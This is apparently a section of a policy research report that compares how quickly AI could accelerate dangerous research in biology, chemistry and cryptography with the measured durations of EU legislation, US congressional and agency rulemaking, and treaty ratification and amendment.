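With a factor of 2 throughout, the project takes 19.5 months and is 1.8 times as fast. At the highest speedups it takes 3.6 months, three of which are spent waiting for biological processes. If nine of the twelve laboratory months were waiting, instead of the assumed three, the project would still take about 9.4 months at the highest speedups, which is less than four times as fast. The factor of 2 for mental work comes from publications up to 2025 and may be too low for the models of late 2026. If so, the middle column is a better guide to the near future, because mental work could speed up a lot while laboratories change slowly.

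Hebenstreit and colleagues also asked eight senior biomedical researchers to compare the highest figures with projects they had led, which had taken six years on average. All seven who answered about experimental design thought the estimate was too high. Seven of the eight thought the same about running experiments, and seven about generating hypotheses. They found large speedups more plausible for ethics approval and for writing papers. Eight people is a very small sample, and some of their doubts about mental work may already be out of date. But their doubts about experiments rest on things like the time it takes to draw blood from 200 people.

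The study lists several kinds of limits:

- **Biology:** cells divide, animals develop and tumours grow at their own pace.
- **Equipment:** automated laboratories are expensive, hard to fix remotely and poorly suited to projects that often change direction.
- **Data:** scientists seldom publish failed experiments, so AI models have little chance to learn from them.
- **Institutions:** average times for ethics approval range from 50 to 138 days, and a preprint takes an average of 199 days to appear in a journal.
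- **People:** humans still have to oversee some decisions, and all eight researchers rated the scientific community's ability to absorb new tools as at least a moderate limit.

Someone trying to cause harm can ignore some of these delays. A secret weapons project needs no ethics approval or peer review, so the length of an ordinary published project overstates how long it would take, with or without AI. But it must still wait for biological processes, and it may have a harder time getting access to a good automated laboratory.

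### How speedup figures mislead

People are poor judges of how much time AI saves them. In METR's 2025 randomised trial, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them 20 percent faster. METR's newer data suggest that more recent tools do speed programmers up, so the trial is a poor guide to current AI. It is still a good reason to distrust self-reported time savings, including the seven hours a week that scientists reported to Codreanu and colleagues.

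Forecasts are even weaker evidence. In an OpenAI survey, 97.6 percent of 250 respondents expected AI to bring forward an important discovery in their field. *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (EconoTimes, 2026) points out that the question was about an imagined discovery ten years away, and that the answers don't show that AI has sped anything up.

A project can also speed up much less than one of its tasks. One company that runs automated laboratories said it could produce publishable data 90 times faster, in 24 hours instead of three months. By its own figures, the time to publication only halved, from about two years to one. In another case that Hebenstreit and colleagues cite, a team used AI and automation to engineer proteins. The project still took six months, compared with the usual six to twelve, partly because of shipping delays. The team thought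 continuous operation could cut this to a week or two.

Some of the highest speedup figures describe how many experiments a laboratory can do at once. An automated chemistry system ran 688 experiments in eight days, about 40 times the manual rate, by handling sixteen samples in parallel around the clock. This lets chemists search much more widely, but it helps less when each experiment depends on the result of the last.

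A theoretical discovery may also be far from a usable hazard. In November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found by an internal Claude model, that attacks certain lattice problems. Problems of this general kind underlie many of the ciphers meant to withstand quantum computers. A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, concluded in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the algorithm doesn't break the main US standards. But it expected the attack to improve and advised organisations to keep moving to quantum-resistant ciphers. The governance gap for those standards hasn't begun, but lawmakers have had a warning. The attack on HAWK was more practical, but nobody had deployed HAWK, so no messages or money depended on it.

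### Which hazards could arrive sooner

Broken ciphers and other attacks on software could arrive much sooner, because nearly every step of the research happens on a computer, which can also check most of the results. The main exceptions are attacks that need special hardware, such as a large quantum computer. The size of the speedup is uncertain, but the mathematical results suggest it could be far above the factor of about two that METR estimated for the improvement of Anthropic's models on well-specified tasks.

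New toxic chemicals are a mixed case. AI can quickly propose molecules and predict some of their properties, but making and testing them is still physical work. Automated chemistry could considerably shorten a project that consists mostly of searching through candidates, but it would not shorten the wait for long-term effects to appear.

Among new hazards, pathogens remain the most dependent on slow experiments. Going by the biomedical estimates, current AI might shorten a three-year project to a little under two years, and even with much better AI, researchers would still wait months for organisms to grow. Hebenstreit and colleagues deliberately left out the possibility that computer simulations will replace many of these experiments. If that happens, new pathogens could arrive sooner than these estimates imply.

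All of this concerns new techniques. Without any new research, AI could also help more people carry out a dangerous technique that specialists already know.

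## Measuring how long legislation and agency rules take

Published estimates of how long US agencies take to make important rules range from thirteen months, for major rules across the government, to twelve and a half years, for those of the workplace safety regulator. Most of this spread arises because researchers measured from different starting events, included different rules and used different kinds of average. The same choices affect figures for EU laws and acts of Congress, so a number like "four years" means little unless the reader knows what it measures.

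The choice between mean and median matters because lawmaking has a minimum length but no maximum. Suppose an agency finishes five rules, which take one, one, two, three and thirteen years. The mean is four years, although four of the five rules took less than that. The median, or middle value, is two years. It better describes the typical case, but it would still be two years if the slowest rule had taken thirty. Someone worried that a hazard could stay unregulated for a decade also needs to know how long the slowest rules took.

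### EU laws

The European Parliament's *Developments and trends in the ordinary legislative procedure* covers the 415 laws that the EU completed under its usual procedure in the 2019–2024 parliamentary term. On average, a law took 20 months from the Commission's proposal to the signing of the final text. The Parliament and the Council agreed on 355 of the laws at first reading, meaning the Council accepted the text from the Parliament's first formal vote. These took 17 months on average, while the 60 that went to a second reading took 39.

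Some of the 39 months came from having an election in the middle of the process, so the figure is not a reliable measure of how long a controversial law takes. About half of the second-reading laws set up spending programmes for the EU's 2021–2027 budget. The old Parliament had voted on them before the 2019 elections, and the new one had to finish the negotiations.

The first-reading average also mixes ordinary laws with emergency measures. For Brexit, COVID-19 and the war in Ukraine, the Parliament often used an urgent procedure, which took 1.7 months on average. Without the urgent files, the average was 20 months for first readings and 24 for all laws. In the previous term, when the Parliament hardly used the urgent procedure, first readings averaged 18 months, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Co-decision procedure* (2024). Ordinary laws therefore probably took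 about two months longer than in the previous term, even though the overall first-reading average fell from 18 months to 17.

An average taken partway through a term tends to be too low, because quick laws finish first while slow ones are still under negotiation. On the same page, first readings had averaged 15 months and second readings 37 months four and a half years into the 2019–2024 term. By the end of the term, the averages had risen to 17 and 39 months.

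Even the final averages leave out proposals that never became law or haven't yet. The Commission withdrew 43 proposals during the term, and the European Parliament (2024) listed 119 as pending in April 2024. One unfinished proposal, on coordinating social security systems, dates from 2016. Member states rejected the provisional deals that negotiators reached in 2019 and 2021, so the average still excluded the proposal after more than seven years.

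A law on a new hazard will probably take longer than the 17-month average, which includes many laws that needed little negotiation. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Adoption of OLP acts per legislative term* (OLP is the ordinary legislative procedure) counts 118 laws that the institutions concluded without a trilogue, compared with 28 in the previous term. Some of the 118 were urgent, and others gathered existing law into a single text. The AI Act, by contrast, had already taken more than two and a half years when its negotiators reached a deal.

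These figures also stop at signature, and a law may not bind anyone until later, as with the AI Act. If the law is an EU directive, each member state must first write it into national law.

### Acts of Congress

Most bills in the US Congress never become law. *The work of the 116th Congress*, from the European Parliamentary Research Service, reports that members introduced 16,601 bills and resolutions in the Congress of 2019 to 2021, and that only 2 percent became law. That somewhat overstates the failure rate, because some resolutions only express one chamber's opinion and can't become law. But passing even one chamber is hard. Brookings (2017), a Washington think tank, found that the House passed 682 bills in 2013–2014, when members introduced 6,030, and 896 in the next two years, when members introduced 6,634.

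The 2 percent figure is the share of bills that pass, not the chance that Congress will act on a given hazard. Introducing a bill takes little effort, and between 1973 and 2016 the average member introduced 20 proposals per Congress. If ten members introduce competing bills on a new toxin and one passes, the other nine count as failures even though Congress has acted. A proposal from the European Commission is more like a bill that congressional leaders have already decided to push, which is one reason the EU seems to complete a much larger share of its proposals.

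A bill can also fail while its text becomes law inside a larger one. The Center for Effective Lawmaking (2024), a university research group, followed Senate bills that got past the committee stage in 2017–2018. It found that 24 percent became law on their own, 7 percent became law as part of other laws, 20 percent passed the Senate but didn't become law, and 49 percent didn't pass the Senate. The number that became law inside larger bills rose from 36 in that Congress to 102 in the Congress of 2021–2022.

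*A Network-Based Measure of Cosponsorship Influence on Bill Passing* (2024) gives the time from introduction to passage for bills that pass a chamber. The median was 98 days in the House and 148 days in the Senate, and the means were 148 and 196 days. Enactment takes longer because the other chamber and the president still have to act. Adding the two medians wouldn't give the total time to enactment, partly because the chambers can work on matching bills at the same time.

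A bill's recorded dates can greatly understate how long it took to pass, because unpassed bills lapse at the end of each two-year Congress and get a new number and date if supporters reintroduce them. If a proposal fails in three Congresses and passes 100 days into the fourth, its recorded time is at most 100 days, though the effort took more than six years. To measure the full time, a researcher has to trace the text back through its earlier versions.

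The time limit also makes late bills look fast. A bill introduced three months before a Congress ends either passes within three months or expires. *How coalition size shapes bill cosponsorship in the U.S. Congress* (2026), which measures how quickly bills gather supporters, corrects for a similar effect. The researchers shuffled introduction dates among bills 1,000 times, requiring that every bill still finish gathering supporters before its Congress ended. Late bills looked faster in the shuffled data too, so the researchers counted only the extra speed in the actual data as a real rush.

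Congress passes laws faster near the end of each two-year term. Of the 344 laws it enacted in 2019–2021, 151 passed in the last two months, according to the Pew Research Center. Legis1, a website about Congress, reports that the current Congress enacted 101 laws in its first 534 days. Since 2003, the total has typically almost doubled between that point and the end of the term.

When a law passes may depend more on the congressional calendar than on when its supporters are ready. If so, a hazard that arrives three months earlier stays unregulated for three months longer.

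Congress passes fewer laws than it did in the 1950s, but they are longer. Roll Call (2022) reports that Congress enacted an average of 828 bills per two-year term in that decade and 339 in the decade before the article. The Congress of 2019–2021 enacted more pages of law than any other since at least 1947. The fall in the number of laws is sometimes cited as evidence of gridlock, but it doesn't necessarily mean that each provision takes longer to pass. A minor provision may, however, now have to wait until it can be included in a big bill.

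### Why estimates for US agency rules differ

The thirteen-month estimate comes from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, which in 2015 reviewed 361 major rules issued between 2005 and 2014. A rule is major if it affects the economy by $100 million or more a year. Cato counted from a rule's first entry in the Unified Agenda, the government's regular list of rules in preparation, to its final publication. The median was 401 days. Almost half the rules (167) took less than a year, but 40 took more than five years, and six of those took more than ten.

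GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) gives a much longer estimate for a single agency, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety. GAO, the Government Accountability Office, audits federal agencies for Congress. It examined 58 significant standards that OSHA finished between 1981 and 2010. They took 93 months on average, or nearly eight years, ranging from 15 months to about 19 years.

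Two other estimates fall in between. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2009) found that 16 rules took a mean of just over four years, ranging from about one year to nearly fourteen. *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights* (2016), by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, gives a mean of 2.4 years for economically significant rules, which are roughly the same as major rules.

| Source | Rules counted | Clock starts | Average | Result |
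|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cato Institute | 361 major rules, 2005–2014 | First entry in the Unified Agenda | Median | 1.1 years |
| Public Citizen | Economically significant rules over about 20 years | Based on the Unified Agenda | Mean | 2.4 years |
| GAO, 2009 | 16 significant rules from four agencies, 2006–2008 | Agency's own estimate of when it began | Mean | Just over 4 years |
| GAO, 2012 | 58 OSHA standards, 1981–2010 | First public notice of the work, or else the agenda entry | Mean | 7.8 years |

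Cato reports a median and Public Citizen a mean, which could explain most of the difference between their figures. Cato gives no mean, but its breakdown allows a rough estimate. If the rules that took under a year averaged six months, those that took one to five years averaged two years, those that took five to ten years averaged seven years, and the six slowest rules averaged twelve years, the mean would be about 1.9 years, much closer to Public Citizen's figure.

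Some of the remaining difference may come from rules that agencies published before listing them in the agenda. Cato's sample includes 22 such final rules, and leaving them out raises the median from 401 days to 440. *On Midnight Regulation* (2016), from the centre-right think tank American Action Forum, criticises Public Citizen for excluding such rules from a companion paper. At the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, excluding them raises the average from 197 days to 376.

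The American Action Forum also objects to how the companion paper dated the start of each rule. Public Citizen assumed that agendas came out every April 1 and October 1, then moved the start back three months. Some agendas came out in July or December. If Public Citizen used the same method for its 2.4-year average, the true average is probably lower. But errors of a few months can't explain most of the 12.5 years that Public Citizen gives for OSHA's economically significant rules.

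The mix of agencies has a larger effect. For its 2009 report, GAO picked four rules from each of four agencies. The average was just over one year at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), just over three at the Department of Transportation, five and a half at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and seven at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Replacing the four FDA rules with four more from the SEC would have cut the overall mean from four years to about 2.6, if the SEC's average had stayed the same. GAO warned that its sample of 16, chosen from a period in which agencies issued more than 7,000 rules, wasn't representative.

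The studies conflict much less when they look at a single agency. They all find OSHA very slow, and the four OSHA rules in Cato's sample took a decade on average. Cato's median was about two and a half years at the EPA's air pollution office and just over one year at the agency that runs the public health insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid. A routine change in what such a programme pays counts as a major rule because it can easily move more than $100 million a year, but the time it takes is weak evidence of how long an agency would need to regulate a new chemical.

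The measured time also depends heavily on the start date. For most of the 16 rules in GAO's 2009 report, agencies took at least as long to develop the proposal as to finish the rule afterward. An FDA rule on drug labelling for physicians took thirteen years in all, with nearly five of them between the proposal and the final rule. OSHA's rules took an average of 93 months, including 39 after the proposal. In both cases, counting only from the proposal would leave out more than half of the total.

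Public Citizen's yearly figures suggest that rulemaking has slowed, but an average by year of completion also rises when agencies finish old projects. Economically significant rules finished in 2015 had taken 3.4 years on average, the longest in its data until then, and those finished in the first part of 2016 had taken 3.8. Adding one rule that took 19 years to 39 rules that averaged 2.4 years would raise the mean by about five months. OSHA's rule on silica dust, which damages the lungs, was finished in 2016 after more than 19 years.

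Rules with an advance notice, which adds a round of comment before the agency writes its proposal, took 4.4 years on average, about twice as long as rules without one. Dropping the advance notice wouldn't necessarily save two years. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* points out that agencies may use advance notices for rules that are unusually complicated or contentious.

### The ossification debate

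Many legal scholars think added procedure has slowed agency rulemaking since the mid-1970s. They call this ossification, and the best-known statement of the argument is a 1992 article by the law professor Thomas McGarity. Courts have demanded fuller explanations, presidents have added White House reviews, and Congress has required studies of matters such as a rule's effect on small businesses. In this view, these requirements together keep agencies from issuing needed rules in a reasonable time and lead some to avoid rulemaking altogether.

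OSHA's record partly supports the argument. In GAO's data, the average time rose from 70 months for standards finished in the 1980s to 118 months in the 1990s, then fell to 91 months in the 2000s. But OSHA finished only 10 standards in the 2000s, down from 23 in the 1990s. It may have given up on some of the hardest rules or left them unfinished. In that case, added procedure would reduce the number of finished standards rather than raise the average time.

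*Testing the Ossification Thesis* (Yackee and Yackee, 2012) examined the rules that the Interior Department, which manages federal land and wildlife, proposed and issued through notice and comment from 1950 to 1990. It compared the years up to 1975 with the years after on how many rules the department issued, how often proposals became final rules, how long this took, and whether officials turned to less formal documents instead. It found mixed and fairly weak evidence for ossification. Even in the later period, agencies could issue historically large numbers of rules relatively quickly.

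The study's main strength is the long period it covers. Research based on the Unified Agenda, such as O'Connell (2007), starts in 1983, after the supposed slowdown had begun. An earlier study by Yackee and Yackee used government-wide data from 1983 to 2006 and also found no strong evidence of ossification.

But the Interior Department may be a poor guide to other agencies. A rule that adds species to the endangered list probably meets less organised opposition than one that makes a whole industry replace a chemical. Data on proposed rules also exclude rules that officials abandoned before proposing them. Another law professor, Richard Pierce, replied to the study in an article titled "Rulemaking Ossification Is Real." Both sides could be partly right if most rules move quickly while a costly minority has slowed down. A rule on a new toxic chemical would probably belong to that minority.

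Legal Planet estimates that formal White House review took between 3 and 9 percent of the total time for economically significant rules in five sample years, averaging 5.8 percent. By Amdahl's law, making the review instant would speed up the average rule by only about 6 percent. The estimate leaves out the time agencies spend preparing for the review, and a few reviews take far longer. Safety+Health's *Road to rulemaking* reports that the proposed silica rule had been under review for more than two years, although reviews are normally limited to 90 days, with a possible 30-day extension.

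Newer requirements don't seem to explain much of the delay either. Officials told GAO in 2009 that requirements added since 2003 had sometimes taken time to learn, but that two 1980 laws, on paperwork and small businesses, generally took more work. A GAO witness, quoted in EHS Today's *GAO Chief*, said that the office sometimes couldn't tell why a rule had taken OSHA so long.

Agencies can work much faster when an administration gives rules priority. In 2010 Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened financial regulation after the 2008 crisis, and the Affordable Care Act, which expanded health insurance. By the end of 2012, according to the Cato Institute, agencies had finished 61 major rules under the two laws, 26 on finance and 35 on health care. Cato adds that the analysis behind hurried rules tends to suffer.

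The 61 rules are good evidence that agencies can finish dozens of major rules within about two years of a new statute, but poor evidence of how long such rules usually take. The count includes only rules finished by the end of 2012 under statutes passed in 2010, so it leaves out any that took three years or more. Dodd-Frank alone called for hundreds of rules, large and small. Some of the health care rules also took effect without prior public comment. Congress had already settled many of the political arguments when it passed the two statutes, and it may not have done so for a new hazard.

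Deadlines may also speed up rulemaking. Congress or a court set a timetable for nine of the 58 OSHA standards, and GAO found that those nine still took about 55 months on average, or more than four and a half years. The other 49 must have averaged about 100 months. Some of the difference probably comes from which rules received deadlines, and Congress also exempted OSHA from certain steps for at least three of the nine.

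### Unfinished rules, early work and later delays

An average based on finished rules excludes rules that are still in progress or never issued. When GAO published its report in 2012, OSHA had been working on rules for silica since 1997, beryllium (a toxic metal) since 2000 and walking surfaces since 2003. None of this time counted towards the 93-month average.

A better method is to follow every rule that agencies start in a given year, including the ones they never finish. Suppose agencies start 100 rules, each for a different hazard. They finish 40 within two years (averaging one year), 20 more in two to five years (averaging 3.5), and 10 more in five to ten years (averaging 7.5). They never finish the other 30. The 70 finished rules took 2.6 years on average. That figure understates the delay, because 40 of the 100 hazards still have no rule after five years and 30 still have none after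 ten.

Most figures also leave out work done before the first public notice. The fuel economy rule in GAO's 2009 sample was one of a series going back to the 1970s, and two EPA rules on drinking water built on an expert panel's work from years earlier. Anyone estimating the governance gap from an agency average has to add this time back. AI might shorten some of this early scientific work, but the published durations wouldn't show it.

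A final rule may also take effect late or not at all. Congress cancelled OSHA's final rule on ergonomics, the fitting of work to the human body. Litigation can add further delay, which Cato excluded from its figures. GAO found that every time the presidency has changed parties since 1981, the new administration has recommended that agencies delay the effective dates of rules issued at the end of the previous one. Even after a rule takes effect, companies may have several years to comply.

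A reasonable first estimate for regulating a new toxic chemical under an existing statute is about two years if the administration makes the rule a priority. If it doesn't, four to eight years is more likely, based on how long EPA and OSHA rules have taken. These estimates end when the final rule is published, so litigation and compliance periods can add to them. If no existing statute covers the chemical, Congress has to pass one first.

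## Measuring how long treaties take, and how some are updated faster

The time a treaty takes has four parts: negotiation, the period from signature to ratification, the wait for entry into force, and any later amendment. An ordinary amendment goes through most of the same stages again.

If a state ratifies a treaty that is already in force, the treaty binds that state from a later date, so the governance gap closes at different times in different countries. Signing alone does little to close the gap, because a state that has signed but not ratified only has to avoid undermining the treaty.

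### How many ratifications a treaty needs

The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took more than seven years to enter into force, from its adoption in December 1997 to February 2005. The Paris Agreement, also on climate change, took less than eleven months, from December 2015 to November 2016.

Both treaties needed 55 countries and 55 percent of emissions to take effect, but Kyoto counted only the 1990 emissions of industrialised countries. The United States, the largest emitter among them, did not ratify, so the others could reach 55 percent only with Russia, which ratified in late 2004.

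Paris also required less than Kyoto. As Fredriksson, Sharma and Wollscheid (2024) point out in *Legal Traditions and the Ratification of the Paris Agreement*, countries must pledge emissions cuts but have no legal duty to achieve them. They studied when 175 countries ratified. Among countries that hadn't yet ratified, those with English-style common law were 71 percent more likely to do so at any given time than those with civil law, which relies more on written codes. They attribute this to common-law countries' preference for flexible commitments. A study of one treaty can't show how the same countries would have treated binding cuts. A ban on a dangerous technique would have to be binding, so Kyoto is probably the better guide to how long one would take.

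The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in September 1996 and still isn't in force thirty years later. It needs ratification by all 44 named states that had nuclear reactors when governments negotiated it. The US Senate rejected it in 1999 (Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues, 2026, *Signed but Not Sealed*). Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, which left the treaty nine ratifications short of the 44 it needs.

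A rule that all 44 states must ratify is hard to satisfy. If each state has a 95 percent chance of ratifying within ten years, independently of the others, the chance that all of them do is 0.95 to the power of 44, or about 10 percent. A treaty that needs any 60 of 190 states will almost certainly reach 60 within ten years, even if each state has only a 50 percent chance. Real states' decisions aren't independent, because states watch one another, but a single state that refuses to ratify can still block the first treaty and not the second.

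A treaty that needs few ratifications can enter into force soon after a shock. The UN General Assembly adopted a convention against the financing of terrorism in 1999. In the three months after the attacks of September 2001, the number of signatories rose from 42 to 131, according to Elsig and Milewicz's *The Politics of Treaty Signature*. Many of those states were then slow to ratify, but the convention needed only 22 ratifications and entered into force in April 2002. But a treaty with such a low threshold may start without the states that matter most.

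### What slows ratification

The largest statistical study covers bilateral investment treaties, in which two countries promise to protect each other's investors. *Delayed Ratification* (Haftel and Thompson, 2011) measured the months from signature to entry into force for 2,595 of these treaties, signed between 1959 and 2007 by 176 states. It used a Cox model, which estimates how a factor changes the chance that a treaty still waiting will enter into force at a given time. This method can include treaties that never entered into force, which a simple average would leave out.

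About half of investment treaties enter into force within two years. In a sample of 2,595 investment treaties, 2,030 were in force by 2007, and more than 90 percent of those had taken less than five years. About 60 percent of the other 565 had been pending for more than five years, including one between France and Chad that had been pending since 1960. Brazil had signed fourteen investment treaties and ratified none.

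Haftel and Thompson scored each country from zero to three, where zero means its legislature had no vote on treaties and three means it required a supermajority. Both countries have to ratify, so the researchers used the higher score of each pair. Where neither legislature had a vote, the model predicts that nearly all treaties enter into force within five years. Where the higher score is two, which means a majority in each of two chambers, it predicts that only about half do. Broader political constraints, such as strong opposition parties, also slowed ratification, but less.

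Investment treaties closely resemble one another, which makes it easier to isolate the effect of domestic rules but also makes these treaties a poor guide to how long a treaty on a new hazard would take. Haftel and Thompson expect slower ratification when a treaty requires a large change from its members.

Elsig and Milewicz also used a Cox model to study 52 treaties open to every state, following 193 states' decisions until 2008. The treaties were concluded between 1990 and 2005 on subjects such as security, human rights and the environment. States with larger missions to the United Nations signed sooner. Each extra diplomat raised the likelihood of signature by 0.8 to 1.9 percent but had no detectable effect on ratification. This is probably because diplomats who helped write a text want their governments to sign it but have little influence over legislatures at home.

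Elsig and Milewicz found that domestic political constraints had no significant effect on ratification. This seems to contradict Haftel and Thompson, but Elsig and Milewicz tested only a broad index of constraints, not the rules for approving treaties, which Haftel and Thompson found had the larger effect on investment treaties. Elsig and Milewicz also found that, at any given time, states were 43 to 45 percent more likely to ratify a security treaty than an environmental one. That is mildly encouraging for treaties on new weapons, though their security category also includes crime and diplomatic relations.

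The best source for an average in years is an older one, Korula's *Post-Negotiation Impasses in the Environmental Domain* (1992), which covered 61 environmental treaties adopted after 1972 and 31 European parties, including the European Community. On average, a treaty took 4.2 years from adoption to enter into force for a given party. Averages for individual parties ranged from 3.0 to 6.5 years. Treaties on the atmosphere took 2.5 years, and those on river and sea pollution took 5.2. The Nordic countries averaged 3.5 years and the rest of Europe 4.3, but Korula found no significant difference between East and West.

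These averages are too low to forecast how long a new treaty will take. Like averages of finished agency rules, they leave out unfinished cases. Korula included only treaties already in force and, for each country, only those it had joined. The sample therefore excludes the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which was adopted in 1982 but had still not entered into force in June 1992.

Research on arms control has less information about how long treaties take, but more about their design. *Treaty legalization, security interests, and ratification of multilateral disarmament treaties* (Onderco and Vignoli, 2025) covers ratification between 1976 and 2020. States were slower to join treaties with stronger obligations, but faster to join those with precise wording and those that gave more authority to outside bodies. States with active rivals took longer, and the evidence that alliances speed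 ratification was weak.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues analyzed a database of 128 arms control agreements and found no significant effect of design on the share of signatories that hadn't ratified. They looked at the number of verification mechanisms, procedures for compliance and disputes, and whether an agreement was bilateral. The share of non-ratifiers doesn't measure how long ratification took. It would be zero for a treaty that every signatory ratified after fifteen years, so the two studies can both be right. The analysis came out of a two-day research event, and its data are rough. For example, the database lists 33 states that signed the Arms Trade Treaty without ratifying it, whereas UN records show 25.

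Based on the work of Haftel and Thompson and of Korula, a successful treaty often takes two to four years to bind a particular state once its text is final. Negotiating the text takes additional time, and there is a considerable chance that the state never ratifies.

### The WHO Pandemic Agreement

The World Health Organization (WHO) is trying to bring a pandemic treaty into force. Its governing body, the World Health Assembly, launched negotiations in December 2021, almost two years into the COVID-19 pandemic, and adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. As of November 2026, the agreement was not yet open for signature.

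The negotiators had left one of the most disputed subjects to a later annex, which has to set out the details of a system for quickly sharing pathogens and their genetic sequences and, in return, the vaccines, tests and treatments that result. Under Article 31 of the text in WHO (2025), the Agreement opens for signature only after the Assembly has adopted this annex.

The Assembly asked a working group to deliver the annex by May 2026. In March 2026 the group extended its talks into late April (WHO, 2026), and WHO then reported that members needed still more time. In May the Assembly moved the deadline to its May 2027 meeting, with the option of a special session in 2026. When the group's ninth meeting ended in November, governments were again aiming for May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

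The Third World Network, an advocacy group for developing countries, says one of the main reasons for the missed deadline was richer countries' reluctance to require binding contracts from those who receive pathogen samples or data. Developing countries fear that without such contracts, they will hand over samples and get no guaranteed share of the vaccines.

*WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), a Third World Network report on the September meeting, describes a more technical dispute over which pathogens the system should cover. Negotiators were converging on a regularly updated list combined with a risk assessment for new pathogens, but they disagreed over whether these would set the limits of the system or only give examples. Many countries, especially richer ones, wanted states to notify WHO within 24 hours of identifying a pathogen with pandemic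 potential. Others wanted to assess the risk first, since a laboratory might find such a pathogen in a remote animal population where it threatened nobody.

Some delegations told the Third World Network that there was no reason to rush, given the stakes. Anne-Claire Amprou, the French ambassador for global health, who co-chaired the original negotiations, warned in Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026) that delay could mean losing the diplomats and health experts who had been there from the beginning. Amprou joined the leadership of the annex talks in November, according to Cullinan's *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (2026).

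Several steps remain before the Agreement binds anyone:

1. The working group finishes the annex, and the Assembly adopts it.
2. The Assembly sets the dates for signature, and states sign.
3. Sixty states ratify under their own constitutional rules.
4. Thirty days after the sixtieth ratification, the Agreement enters into force for those states. Any state that ratifies later has to wait thirty days too.

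The closest precedent is WHO's tobacco treaty, which the Assembly adopted in May 2003 under the same article of WHO's constitution. It needed 40 ratifications and entered into force 21 months after adoption. If the Assembly adopts the annex in May 2027 and ratification takes as long, the Pandemic Agreement will enter into force in about February 2029, more than seven years after negotiations began. The Agreement's higher ratification threshold could add some months. ASIL Insights (2025), a series from the American Society of International Law, also projects that the Agreement's benefits are several years away.

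Even then, the Agreement would only partly address the threat of a new pathogen. It deals mostly with surveillance, preparedness and access to medical products, and under Article 22 WHO has no power to order lockdowns, travel bans or vaccine mandates. The United States, which has withdrawn from WHO, may never join.

### Changing a treaty without a new ratification

Some treaties let their parties change certain provisions quickly. When states ratify such a treaty, they accept that later changes of a specified kind can take effect without another ratification.

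The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has one of the strongest procedures of this kind. Under Article 2, the parties can adopt an "adjustment" that tightens the limits on chemicals the Protocol already covers. A proposal must reach all parties at least six months before the meeting that decides on it. If the parties can't reach consensus, two-thirds of those voting can adopt it, as long as they include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. Six months after the official notice, the adjustment binds every party, including those that voted against it.

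Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which states have to ratify. At a meeting in London in June 1990, the parties adopted both an adjustment and an amendment. The adjustment replaced a planned halving of the main ozone-depleting gases with a complete phase-out by 2000, and it took effect in March 1991, after eight months. The amendment, which added more chemicals, entered into force in August 1992, after 25 months, and only for states that had ratified it. Since the same governments adopted both on the same day, most of the 17-month difference probably comes from ratification. The delay can be much longer for an individual state. The Kigali Amendment of 2016, on refrigerant gases that warm the climate, entered into force in January 2019, but the United States did not ratify it until October 2022.

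The Chemical Weapons Convention has schedules, or lists, of chemicals that states must declare and open to inspection. Article XV allows changes to them as follows:

1. A member state sends a proposal to the head of the organisation that runs the treaty, who has 60 days to evaluate it.
2. The organisation's 41-member Executive Council has 90 days to make a recommendation.
3. If the Council recommends the change, member states have 90 days to object. If none does, the change is final. An objection sends the decision to the annual conference of all members.
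4. The change takes effect for every member 180 days after the official notice of approval.

Without an objection, these periods add up to at most 420 days, or about 14 months. The first change to the schedules took longer. In March 2018 attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England, and that October the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of such agents. The Council backed the proposal in January 2019, but after an objection it went to the conference, which approved it in November. The change took effect in June 2020, 20 months after the proposal and 27 after the attack.

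The Chemical Weapons Convention has always banned Novichok agents as weapons, because it bans any toxic chemical that someone makes or keeps for use as a weapon, whether or not it is on a schedule. The ban would therefore cover a newly invented nerve agent, but there would be a gap in declarations and inspections, which help other states find out whether anyone is making it. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has a similarly broad ban but no inspection system. Changing the basic bans in the Chemical Weapons Convention would require an amendment conference at which no state votes against the change, followed by new ratifications.

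In shipping, governments use tacit acceptance, in which silence counts as consent. The main treaty on ship safety is the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea. Under its 1960 version, an amendment needed active acceptance by two-thirds of the parties, and several amendments adopted in the 1960s and early 1970s never got it. The 1974 version made acceptance the default for most technical rules. Once two-thirds of the governments voting adopt a change, it counts as accepted after a set period, normally two years and never less than one. More than a third of the parties, or parties with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage, can block it by objecting during that period. Otherwise, it takes effect six months after acceptance for every party that hasn't objected.

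A change therefore needs at least about 18 months after adoption to take effect. Governments adopted a code on ship and port security in December 2002, and it took effect in July 2004, close to that minimum but nearly three years after the September 2001 attacks that prompted it. Tacit acceptance can't be used to change the treaty's main articles or its chapter of general provisions, and it doesn't help a proposal that lacks a majority. In October 2025 governments voted to delay by a year a decision on charging ships for their greenhouse gas emissions, a measure that would have taken effect through the same kind of procedure.

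WHO has its own opt-out system for the International Health Regulations, which require states to report dangerous outbreaks and maintain the capacity to detect them. The Assembly adopts a change by vote, and the change then binds every member that doesn't reject it or enter a reservation in time. The Assembly adopted the current Regulations in May 2005, and they took effect in June 2007. In 2022 it cut the period for rejecting later amendments from 18 months to 10. It also cut the wait before they take effect from 24 months to 12, though the 2022 changes were themselves subject to the 24-month wait.

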